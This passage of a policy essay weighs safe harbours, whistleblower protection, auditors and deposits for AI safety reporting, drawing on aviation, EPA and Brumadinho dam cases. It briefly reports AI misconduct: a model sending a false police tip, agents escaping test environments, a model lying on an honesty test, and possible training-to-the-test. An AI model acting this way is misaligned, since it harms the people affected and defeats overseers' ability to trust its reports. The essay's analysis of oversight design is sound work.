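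In the 2003 financial year, the 20 centres handled only about a quarter of the traffic but reported 684 errors, while the other 504 facilities reported 501. Relative to traffic, the centres reported about four times as many errors. Some of the gap may reflect differences in the work, but the government's inspectors did not find it logical that the centres would make so many more errors.

*Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, shows how self-reporting could fail at the Dallas-Fort Worth approach control facility (TRACON). The facility had no automatic alarm, but it could replay radar and voice recordings. From about 1996, its manager had supervisors ask controllers whether they had kept aircraft far enough apart. If a controller said yes, the supervisor closed the case without a replay. From 2002, the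 facility also gave controllers time off if it went a whole quarter without an error, according to Anne Whiteman, the supervisor who exposed the practice.

The facility reported 2 errors in the first half of 2004. In June it began replaying the recordings for every suspected error, and it reported 36 in the second half. The increase came without any new promise of immunity, and the FAA even removed one controller's certification over an error that had previously gone unreported. An increase this large is unlikely at other facilities, because it came partly from how much this one had been hiding.

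Better detection did not solve the problem for long. When investigators returned in 2007, managers were replaying the recordings but misclassifying what they saw. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) identifies 62 events, over about 20 months, that managers had wrongly blamed on pilots or recorded as "non-events". Fifteen were in the two most serious categories of error. The facility had three radar sensors whose readings could differ by as much as 300 feet, and managers often chose a reading that showed enough distance between aircraft instead of the one the controller had been watching. An AI developer has a similar choice when it can count a model's refusals as either right or wrong answers.

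The investigators found compelling evidence that the misclassification was deliberate but could not establish a motive, so the case does not prove that fear of punishment leads people to hide errors. Dallas was also atypical. Managers had misclassified only 3 of the 372 events that inspectors sampled at other facilities, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009).

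The Dallas case shows that protecting the person who made the mistake may not be enough. Controllers there reported possible errors, but their managers then reclassified them. The quality manager who reviewed these decisions reported to the same managers, who also wrote the quality manager's performance evaluation. In 2012 the FAA moved investigations to three regional offices. This made them more independent but left 16 people to do work that at least 300 had done before, most likely part-time.

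### Immunity for American controllers

In July 2008, three months after the second Dallas report, the FAA began a voluntary programme that protects controllers from discipline if they report their own errors. An FAA official told The Washington Times (2008) that penalty-free reporting would "help to remove a punitive safety culture". The programme had received more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011.

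The official count of controllers' errors rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 financial years, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed most of this rise to better reporting, including the new programme. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) has data that can be used to check this explanation. The high-altitude centres already detected errors automatically, so a promise of immunity should have had little effect on their error counts. The figures below for towers and approach control are the total minus the centres' errors.

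| Facilities | Errors in 2009 | Errors in 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with automatic detection | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| Towers and approach control | 881 | 1,398 | +59% |
| Towers and approach control, without 147 reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |

The last row leaves out landings in Southern California that counted as errors only because the FAA withdrew a waiver. Without them, the facilities that relied largely on self-reports had almost the same increase as the centres. If controllers' real performance changed equally in both groups, immunity explains very little of the rise in the official count. The comparison is rough because better replay tools were also helping facilities confirm errors. In FAA's *Management Challenge*, the agency accepts that the programme was only one of several causes.

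But the official count leaves out much of what the programme (ATSAP) collected. About half of the reports of specific events concerned something missing from the FAA's official database, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012). In the 2011 financial year there were about 5,300 such reports, compared with 1,895 errors in the official count. This is probably the best evidence that protection brings in information a regulator would otherwise miss. It is imperfect because many of the reports may have described minor problems, and nobody checked them. The committees that reviewed the reports did not question local managers about these events, for fear of exposing the controllers and discouraging others from reporting.

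### What a count of reports can measure

A rise in voluntary reports can mean that people are making more mistakes or that they are admitting more of them. Suppose air traffic controllers make 1,000 errors in one year and report 10% of them, then make 500 the next year and report 40%. Reports double from 100 to 200, even though errors halve. NASA cautions against using the reports it receives for statistics because people choose whether to submit them, according to *Get Out of Jail Free*, an episode of the podcast Ready For Takeoff.

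The share of events that people report also varies with the type of event. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. The share may be that high because nobody blames pilots for these collisions.

None of the figures from Denmark, Belgium or the United States shows that more reporting led to fewer accidents. In the United States, the number of controller errors in the most severe class rose from 37 in 2009 to 55 in 2011, while the immunity programme was expanding. This shows that reporting can increase without safety improving, though it doesn't mean the programme made flying more dangerous.

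Voluntary reports are much better for finding individual hazards, because a single report can be enough to identify one. One set of American reports revealed that controllers and pilots were not communicating properly about a Chicago runway that construction had shortened, and the FAA changed its procedures nationwide. Danish reports drew attention to aircraft that nearly strayed onto runways in use.

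A margin trigger has to detect a change in a quantity, and voluntary reports cannot do that reliably. If an AI regulator received 10 reports of agents leaving their test environments last year and 30 this year, it would not know whether agents had become harder to contain or engineers had become more willing to report them. The regulator could still learn from voluntary reports about dangers that no trigger covers.

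### When the reporter is a company

NASA can return the part of a safety report that identifies the pilot and still use the rest, because thousands of other pilots fly similar aircraft. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a regulator that learns a model is close to a limit must know whose it is, so margin reports can be confidential but not anonymous.

A company may also face more kinds of legal action than a pilot does. A pilot may worry mainly about the licence, which the FAA controls and can promise not to act against. An AI developer may face lawsuits from people it has harmed, claims from its investors and action by several regulators, and no single agency can waive all of these. In California and New York, for example, a candid incident report could reach the attorney general, who seeks the penalties. In the aviation programme, NASA's role prevents reports from being passed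 to the enforcer in this way.

The aviation evidence applies more directly inside a company. An engineer who left a test environment open to the internet is in much the same position as a controller who let two aircraft get too close, and may be more willing to tell a manager if the company promises not to punish honest mistakes. But the manager must then tell the regulator, and at Dallas reporting failed at this step.

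In a review of nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well. Learning requires people to speak freely, but holding them accountable may mean fining them for what they reveal. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each purpose. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, alongside its enforcement powers.

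An AI regulator could require a report whenever an indicator passes a fixed level, and penalise companies that don't send one. A separate body with no power to impose penalties could receive voluntary reports of near misses, puzzling results and doubts about a test. The regulator could compare figures from the compulsory reports over time, and might learn from the voluntary ones that it was tracking the wrong figures.

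### Safe harbours for AI developers

A **safe harbour** is a legal promise that a report made in good faith will bring no penalty, or a smaller one. The pilot that GovAI recommends is a sensible way to start, since the aviation figures are not enough to predict how companies will respond. The independent investigations in the same brief would help test the pilot, because investigators could find what a company had left out of its report.

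The Trump administration may have begun a broader experiment. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (14 November 2026), the Super Intelligence Force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly told the agencies that existing standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing information. This would be a marked change from October, when the group warned companies about delayed notification.

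This account needs confirmation. Emergent sells AI software, and its article relies on one unnamed official. The article dates the meeting to a Thursday in one passage and to 14 November, a Saturday, in another.

If the account is accurate, the policy is only advice, and each agency would have to decide how to apply it. Federal agencies cannot waive a state's penalties or a victim's right to sue under state law, so a company's lawyers might still advise against reporting. A 12-month limit adds uncertainty, because it is unclear whether the promise would still apply if a company reported in the eleventh month and the agency finished its inquiry in the fourteenth. The policy also concerns incidents, so it would do little for a company whose safety margin was shrinking before anything had gone wrong.

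### Does a safe harbour excuse negligence?

Critics can object that safe harbours let careless companies avoid punishment by filing a report. A developer might skip its security checks, let an agent break into another company's computers, and then escape a fine by reporting the break-in promptly. Rivals that had paid for proper checks would gain nothing from them.

The American controllers' programme gives this objection some support. Its committees accepted a report about a controller who watched a video player on duty, which the inspectors considered misconduct and not a safety problem. In another case, a trainee who had been certified on a position for only eight days let a small plane and a Boeing 737 get dangerously close. Local managers wanted to retrain them, but the committee refused, citing "a lack of performance history". Committees ordered extra training in only 108 of about 8,500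 cases in the 2011 financial year. The inspectors warned that the programme could come to look like an amnesty.

The rules of existing schemes suggest several ways to prevent this:

| Scheme | Deadline for protection | What the reporter avoids | What remains punishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's programme | 10 days from when the person knew or should have known | A fine or suspension, but not a finding of violation | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and lack of competence |
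| Danish law | 72 hours from the event | Prosecution and discipline | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse |
| FAA programme for controllers | 24 hours from learning of the event; none if the report is the only source | Discipline | Gross negligence and illegal activity |

A regulator could protect the report but not the conduct, by promising not to use a company's report as evidence while remaining free to act on evidence from elsewhere. This works well in aviation, where radar, other pilots and controllers may all have recorded the same event. It works less well for an unreleased AI model, because the developer may hold all the evidence. If the regulator could not use anything derived from the report, as under NASA's programme, the conduct would in practice be protected too. An AI safe harbour should therefore let the regulator demand the underlying logs and order repairs,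 even if the regulator gives up the right to impose a fine. Similarly, in Denmark, an air traffic controller who reports an error may still have to retrain or stop working certain positions, as long as the purpose is safety and not punishment.

Legislators could also exclude recklessness from protection, but they would have to word this carefully. New Zealand's aviation authority tries to punish only recklessness, although its law also makes carelessness an offence. It believes this wording discourages people from reporting, since almost any mistake can look careless afterwards. The American committees had trouble agreeing on what "gross negligence" meant, so the FAA and the controllers' union added cases in which someone "knowingly introduced an unacceptable level of risk". The inspectors doubted that this would be clearer. For AI, specific examples might work better than general terms.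 A company that did not know its test environment was open to the internet could keep its protection, while one that knew and ran the test anyway would lose it.

A safe harbour can also expire if the report is late, so it matters when the deadline starts. Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and reported it nine days later. Under a Danish-style limit of 72 hours from the event, protection would have expired on 21 July, before Anthropic knew about the tip. Under a limit of 10 days from discovery, Anthropic would have kept its protection with a day to spare. A deadline that runs from the event would also discourage developers from searching old test records, because anything they found would be too old to qualify. It is better to count from when the company knew or should have known about the event, as NASA's programme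 does.

Repeat cases are more difficult. Global Aviation Information Network reproduces an Alaska Airlines policy that allows discipline for a "series of errors", defined as more than one, if they show a general lack of care. Such a rule would discourage an AI developer from reporting the repeat cases that can reveal a trend. NASA's approach suits AI better because pilots can report as often as they like and lose the waiver only if the FAA has formally found a violation in the past five years.

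Companies need less immunity for margin reports than for incident reports. A developer whose model scores 74 when the reporting level is 70 has broken no rule, so there is usually nothing to punish. The company is more likely to worry about publicity, which confidentiality addresses, or about new restrictions. Immunity would matter only if the report revealed an earlier breach, such as a skipped test that the company had claimed to run. Regulators could therefore penalise companies that don't report a shrinking margin without offering much in return for reports.

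### Protecting staff who speak up

Neither of the Dallas practices came to light through the FAA's reporting systems. Whiteman complained to two official hotlines in 2002, and FAA headquarters told her it could not substantiate her claims. In 2004 she went to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives warnings from government employees and investigates retaliation against them. It referred her safety claims to the transportation secretary, who passed them to the department's inspector general. The inspector general's investigators were the first people from outside the FAA to replay the recordings. They confirmed both incidents she had described and found five more within a two-month period.

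Whiteman said her superiors had retaliated against her and her co-workers had harassed her. The Special Counsel's office opened an investigation, and the FAA promoted her soon after she filed her complaint. In 2007 she came forward again, with a retired controller and a colleague whose name the investigators kept confidential. So a protected route outside the organisation had worked twice where internal complaints, quality reviews and headquarters oversight had failed.

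An AI company's staff may need the same kind of reporting route if managers relabel a bad test result or leave it out. SB 53's whistleblower protection might not cover an engineer outside the risk team who noticed a missing test score but had no evidence of a specific and substantial danger. A law that created a margin trigger could protect any employee who disclosed a missing, altered or unreported measurement, without requiring proof that a disaster was near.

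Such a law would also have to make companies keep their records. The FAA required facilities to keep radar and voice data for only 45 days, so the investigators could not replay most of the seven years in which Dallas had relied on controllers' own accounts. An employee's warning about a suppressed test would be just as hard to confirm if the AI company had already deleted the logs.

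## Would a company in a race report its own breach?

A company that cared only about money would usually hide a breach if reporting it meant a long delay, because California's and New York's fines are small and outsiders might never find out. It would probably report the breach if the notice were confidential and did not stop its work. Real companies don't always calculate this way, and AI developers have disclosed some incidents that nobody else was likely to discover. But most of what American polluters reported about themselves was faulty paperwork. In Brazil, an inspection firm certified a mining dam even though the firm's own analyses showed that the dam fell short of the required level. Several AI developers have also dropped their own rules or found reasons not to apply them.

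### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a developer finds that its newest model has passed a limit. (The figures in this example are invented for illustration.) If it reports the breach, it must hold the model back for four weeks, at a cost of $100 million a week, and it loses another $50 million through damage to its reputation. The report therefore costs $450 million. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out, so a firm moved only by cost will report when:

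*cost of reporting < chance of being caught × cost of being caught*

California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If a single fine were the only cost of being caught, the company would save $449 million by staying silent, even if detection were certain. With a 30% chance of detection, the cost of being caught would have to reach $1.5 billion before reporting made sense. That is 3% of turnover for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine is also 3% of turnover, so a regulator that relied on fines alone would have to impose the maximum every time.

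However, a company that gets caught usually loses more than the fine. The regulator may order the same four-week delay, and the publicity will probably be at least as bad. The last column of the table assumes that discovery costs the company the same $450 million as reporting, so the fine only has to offset the chance that the breach is never discovered.

| Chance of being caught | Total cost of being caught that makes reporting worthwhile | Fine needed if discovery brings the same delay and publicity |
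|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5 billion | $4.05 billion |
| 30% | $1.5 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 60% | $750 million | $300 million |
| 90% | $500 million | $50 million |
| 100% | $450 million | Any fine at all |

Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 90% cuts the necessary fine by about 95%. A legislature unwilling to pass billion-dollar fines therefore has good reason to fund inspectors.

A close rival makes silence more attractive. Suppose a competitor is two weeks behind. The first two weeks of delay still cost $100 million each, but then the competitor releases first and starts to win customers, so the third and fourth weeks cost $400 million each. The report now costs $1.05 billion. With a 30% chance of detection, the cost of being caught would have to reach $3.5 billion, or 7% of turnover.

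If a report caused no automatic delay, it would cost the company only the $50 million in reputational damage, and being caught hiding a breach would have to cost only about $167 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. This is another reason to set the reporting level below the stopping level.

### Self-reporting and races in theory

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) use the same condition in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, an authority inspects people at random, fines those who have done something harmful, and offers a smaller fine to anyone who reports themselves. People report themselves if the smaller fine is no more than the larger fine multiplied by the chance of inspection. If the chance is 30% and the larger fine is $10 million, the authority should set the smaller fine at $3 million.

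If the penalty for self-reporting equals the penalty an offender would otherwise face on average, no more people commit the harmful act, but the authority has fewer people to inspect. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 firms have broken a rule, and the authority inspects 30% of firms that haven't reported a breach. Without self-reporting, it inspects 300 firms. With self-reporting, the 200 offenders come forward, and it inspects 240 of the other 800. Some inspection is still necessary, because a firm that has no risk of being caught will report only if reporting carries no penalty.

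The model fits AI imperfectly. In the model, the authority determines how much someone loses by reporting, but an AI developer would mainly lose time and customers, and a regulator only partly controls those losses. The people in the model also know what they have done, whereas a developer has to test its AI system to find out how dangerous it is, and may prefer not to.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe why firms hesitate to look for their own violations. Once a firm has found a problem, an unhappy employee may reveal it, and a court can demand the records. Kolt and colleagues warn similarly that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some AI developers from testing rigorously.

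In the first example, the developer might think its next test had a 20% chance of showing a breach. Running the test and reporting honestly would then cost it $90 million on average (20% of $450 million), so skipping the test would no longer pay if the penalty for missing it were more than $90 million. That is far less than the $1.5 billion needed to stop the developer from hiding a result it already has. The regulator would hardly need to investigate, because it would know when the result was due. But the developer could still run the test badly on purpose, so the regulator would also have to check some of the tests.

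Kaplow and Shavell also point to American laws that punish failure to report separately from the harm. Failing to report a release of hazardous substances can bring fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself. The threat of prison gives the manager who decides whether to report a personal reason to do so, which the $450 million does not, because the manager would not personally pay it.

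*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much each would mind losing to another. It also grows when the teams know more about one another's abilities. The model has one winner and no regulator, so it is a poor guide to the size of these effects in practice. But it gives a reason to keep margin reports away from competitors, because if they learned that one company was close to a capability threshold, they would know how far behind they were.

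### Companies that reported their own pollution

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Under the version that took effect in 2000, a company that discovered a violation through regular audits had 21 days to disclose it and 60 days to correct it. The EPA would then waive the punitive part of the fine, though it could still recover whatever the company had gained by breaking the rule. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that caused, or might cause, serious harm.

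In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2007) count nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations under this policy between 1997 and 2003. Their earlier research found that a facility was more likely to report itself if inspectors had visited recently, if it had faced an enforcement action, or if a special programme had singled it out for closer scrutiny. Companies therefore tended to report themselves when they feared being caught, as the cost model predicts. This link is uncertain, however, because other research on the same policy found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use it.

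Regulators inspected facilities less often after the facilities reported their own violations, especially if they had clean records, and the facilities' compliance improved. Fewer inspections alone could reduce the number of recorded violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published version of the study, also found better environmental performance, which is harder to explain by fewer inspections. Still, the companies that chose to report may already have been improving.

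The kinds of violation that companies reported are less encouraging. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 self-reported violations with those the EPA had found through its ordinary enforcement. Faults in reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17.0% of those the EPA had found. In one case the EPA publicised, the telephone company GTE disclosed that it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The EPA counted this as 511 violations.

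A paperwork fault can be serious, for example if firefighters don't know what is stored in a burning warehouse. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore compared the fines before any reduction, and these also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious. Part of the difference may arise because the policy excludes violations involving serious harm. Company auditors may also find missing paperwork more easily than leaks.

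An AI regulator with a similar policy could receive hundreds of reports about late forms and none about a model approaching its limit. A reporting trigger set at a fixed numerical margin would give companies less choice about what to report.

### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale burst at Brumadinho, in Brazil. The SEC (2022) puts the death toll at 270, while the *Q&A* from the human-rights organisation ECCHR gives 272. The German inspection firm TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable.

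Engineers could calculate the dam's safety margin. A stability factor compares the strength holding a dam in place with the forces pushing on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. Brazil required a higher factor for certification. TÜV SÜD's analyses fell short of that level, according to emails that investigators seized and the BBC described in a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Investigators say the firm certified the dam anyway by attaching conditions to the certificate, such as a ban on explosions nearby, which was unrealistic in a mining area.

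In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD employee wrote that the results "leave us in a very vulnerable position", BBC's *Brazil dam* reports. Another wrote in November that the dam had "a liquefaction problem", meaning its solid waste could suddenly behave like a liquid. Two months after the collapse, TÜV SÜD told Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams because its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters".

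Prosecutors allege that Vale executives told a TÜV SÜD engineer to declare the dam stable or risk losing the contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm*. They also allege that Vale had replaced another firm that was reluctant to certify the dam, according to Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam*. If so, TÜV SÜD would have known that it might lose the contract if it refused.

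These are still allegations. Vale's chief financial officer said that senior management never saw the internal documents describing a heightened risk of rupture. Prosecutors charged 16 employees with manslaughter in 2020 (Agência Brasil, 2020), but court hearings were not due to begin until February 2026. Munich prosecutors expect to finish a separate German investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. The SEC accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and misleading investors, and Vale agreed to pay $56 million without admitting or denying the charges, according to Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023).

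Vale also lost more than $4 billion in market value after the collapse, about 70 times the settlement. Even a loss of that size may not deter managers who think it unlikely. If they had put the chance of a collapse at 1%, a financial calculation would have given an expected loss of $40 million. Someone did calculate the dam's "monetised risk", including the probability of failure and the value of the consequences, and the Brazilian government's accident report devotes a chapter to that calculation.

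On paper, the dam had much of what a margin trigger needs, including a required level of safety and an outside inspector. But the company that needed the certificate also chose and paid the inspector, who could change the basis for certification when the result was too low. An AI developer that hires its own testers and lets them adjust the test would create the same temptation.

### AI developers and their own rules

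In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes four cases in which AI developers weakened their published rules or, in her view, failed to apply them. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these rules.

| Company | Its rule | What it did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place | Dropped the rule in February 2026 | It could not bind itself alone while its competitors kept going |
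| OpenAI | Add safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High in cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with measures that might not meet the rule | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant for models that can also work alone for long periods |
| Google | Run new evaluations if an update makes a model materially better | Released a much stronger "Deep Think" mode in February 2026 and pointed to evaluations of an earlier model | The new mode ran on that earlier model |
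| xAI | Do not release a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The model was for coding, so the rule did not apply |

Anthropic's reason is closest to the race theory. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for large training runs would not accept the cost.

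Gallagher adds that, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She describes it as much thinner than the company's main policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. If she is right that only this framework is legally binding, California could fine Anthropic for breaking a promise, such as one to notify the state, only if the promise appears in the framework.

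The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed and that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is reasonable because holding back one model protects people less if a similar one is already available. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could relax its safeguards, and the others would then only need safeguards stronger than that developer's.

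The xAI case shows that people can still dispute which models a fixed numerical limit covers. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. It may have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed the test. To tell which, a regulator would need a second test that the company had not seen.

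Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When Gallagher's group asked again, Google said its additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If she is right, people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of an older one. A rule could avoid this argument by requiring a new test whenever a model's benchmark scores rise by a stated amount, whatever the company calls the model.

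All four rules required a company to do something burdensome, such as pausing, adding safeguards, testing again or holding back a release, and none required only a report. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report, though only on page 29, that its measures might not appear to meet its own standard. The company was evidently more willing to admit the problem than to delay the release. This fits the cost model and offers some hope for a trigger that requires only a report.

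### Disclosures that nobody forced

Fear of being caught doesn't easily explain some disclosures by AI developers. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip, which no investigator had received, and told the State Department about the visa applications. OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, and kept many training and testing jobs paused.

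A sceptic could still find a selfish motive in some of these cases. Anthropic searched its old test runs only after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, when officials and customers were bound to ask other developers whether their models had done something similar. An announcement that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also tells customers how capable it is. But pausing a training job sets a developer back, and a false tip to the police is unlikely to attract customers. Developers' staff may also believe that they should report such things.

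These examples cannot show how often companies report, because the public doesn't see the cases they keep to themselves. Disclosing the police tip and the visa applications also brought embarrassment but no automatic delay. These disclosures are better evidence that companies will make embarrassing reports than that they would make one that cost them $450 million.

Companies have also supported some shared rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul the major US developers promised governments that they would follow their safety frameworks. Kolt and colleagues note that several developers had promised the US government to report their systems' capabilities and limitations. Kolt and two of his co-authors were at Google DeepMind when they worked on their proposal for wider reporting.

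This support makes sense even for a company that cares only about profit. A developer may be reluctant to report voluntarily because its rivals would gain from its honesty, but a law would require them all to report. Kaplan objected to commitments that bound only Anthropic, which is consistent with welcoming a rule that binds every developer. But Anthropic's separate compliance framework suggests that a company can support a law and still prefer to promise little under it.

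### Making a report the cheaper choice

The table below applies several remedies to the example with a close rival, one after another. It assumes that a regulator who reads the report has a 10% chance of ordering the four-week delay anyway.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of being caught | Cost of being caught that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival two weeks behind, with no duty of its own | $1.05 billion | 30% | $3.5 billion |
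| Rival has the same duty | $450 million | 30% | $1.5 billion |
| Report also brings no automatic delay | $90 million | 30% | $300 million |
| Report is also confidential | $40 million | 30% | $133 million |
| Outside evaluators also work inside the company | $40 million | 90% | $44 million |

The final figure is still 44 times California's maximum fine, because the company fears that reporting might lead to a delay. If the company were sure of no delay, a confidential notice might cost it $100,000 in staff and lawyers' time, and a $1 million fine with a 30% chance of detection would be enough to make it report.

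**Equal duties** help because the rival in the example would also have to wait four weeks when it reached the same limit two weeks later. The first company would keep its two-week lead and lose no customers by reporting. This works only if the rival is subject to the law and obeys it. Existing rules leave gaps for smaller developers and companies that did not sign the EU's Code. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it did not propose replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

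**Confidential reports** reduce the damage to a company's reputation, but someone must still decide what other developers should learn. Kolt and colleagues propose sending details of how a company builds its models only to the government. Information about risks, including evidence of dangerous capabilities, would also go to independent experts and participating developers. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own, which gives each company a reason to join.

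Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result is a reason for caution here, because evidence that a rival's model has become dangerous also shows how advanced the rival is. Removing the company's name might not help, since the tests themselves can reveal whose model it is, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. The regulator could instead pass on only what others need to protect themselves. If one company's agents escaped through a flaw in widely used sandbox software, its rivals would need to know about the flaw but not the agents' test scores.

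**Embedded evaluators** are outside testers who work inside a company and have continuing access to its systems. They make detection more likely because they can see test results without waiting for the company to send them, much as the NRC's resident inspectors can look around a nuclear plant. How much they see depends on the terms of access, as the 18-day limit on the Hugging Face investigation showed. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to open each file, or whose funding depends on the company's goodwill, could miss a breach or hesitate to report it. The regulator should therefore set the terms of access and let evaluators contact it directly.

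**Auditors that the company does not choose** would avoid the conflict of interest at Brumadinho. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators approve the auditors, but that would not be enough if a developer could still pick the most lenient firm on the list. It would be better for the regulator to assign the auditor, collect the fee from the developer, and receive the findings at the same time as the developer.

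An independent auditor still needs a standard to check a company against. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the framework requires so little. She prefers the American system for company accounts, in which an independent board writes the standards and the SEC oversees the board. She also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private bodies that compete to develop ways of achieving them. That competition could bring back the problem of lenient inspectors if developers chose which body to hire.

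The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and Gallagher partly agrees. A margin trigger requires less of an auditor than a full safety standard does. The auditor has to confirm that the developer ran the registered test as described and reported the actual score, but doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe.

**Preserved logs** give investigators more time to find a breach. Suppose somebody has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden test result in each year that the records exist. The total chance is 10% if the company deletes its records after one year, and 41% if it must keep them for five. If reporting the breach would cost $450 million, being caught would then have to cost about $1.1 billion, instead of $4.5 billion, to make hiding it as expensive on average as reporting it. An outside custodian should hold a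 copy of the logs, because a company that wanted to hide a result could otherwise alter them.

**Deposits** are the most unusual of these remedies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay money in advance and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The regulator would already hold the money, so it would not have to collect a fine from a company that was fighting it in court or had run out of cash. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a fine can never exceed what the offender owns, and a deposit would ensure that at least some money was available to pay it.

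A deposit does little good if the regulator returns it whenever no breach has been found, because a company that hid a breach well would get its money back. The company should have to earn each repayment with evidence, such as an auditor's confirmation that the company ran every scheduled test and kept complete logs. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 million deposit would cost the company $5 million a year, which a large company could easily afford but a small one might not be able to. The size of the deposit should therefore depend on the company's turnover.
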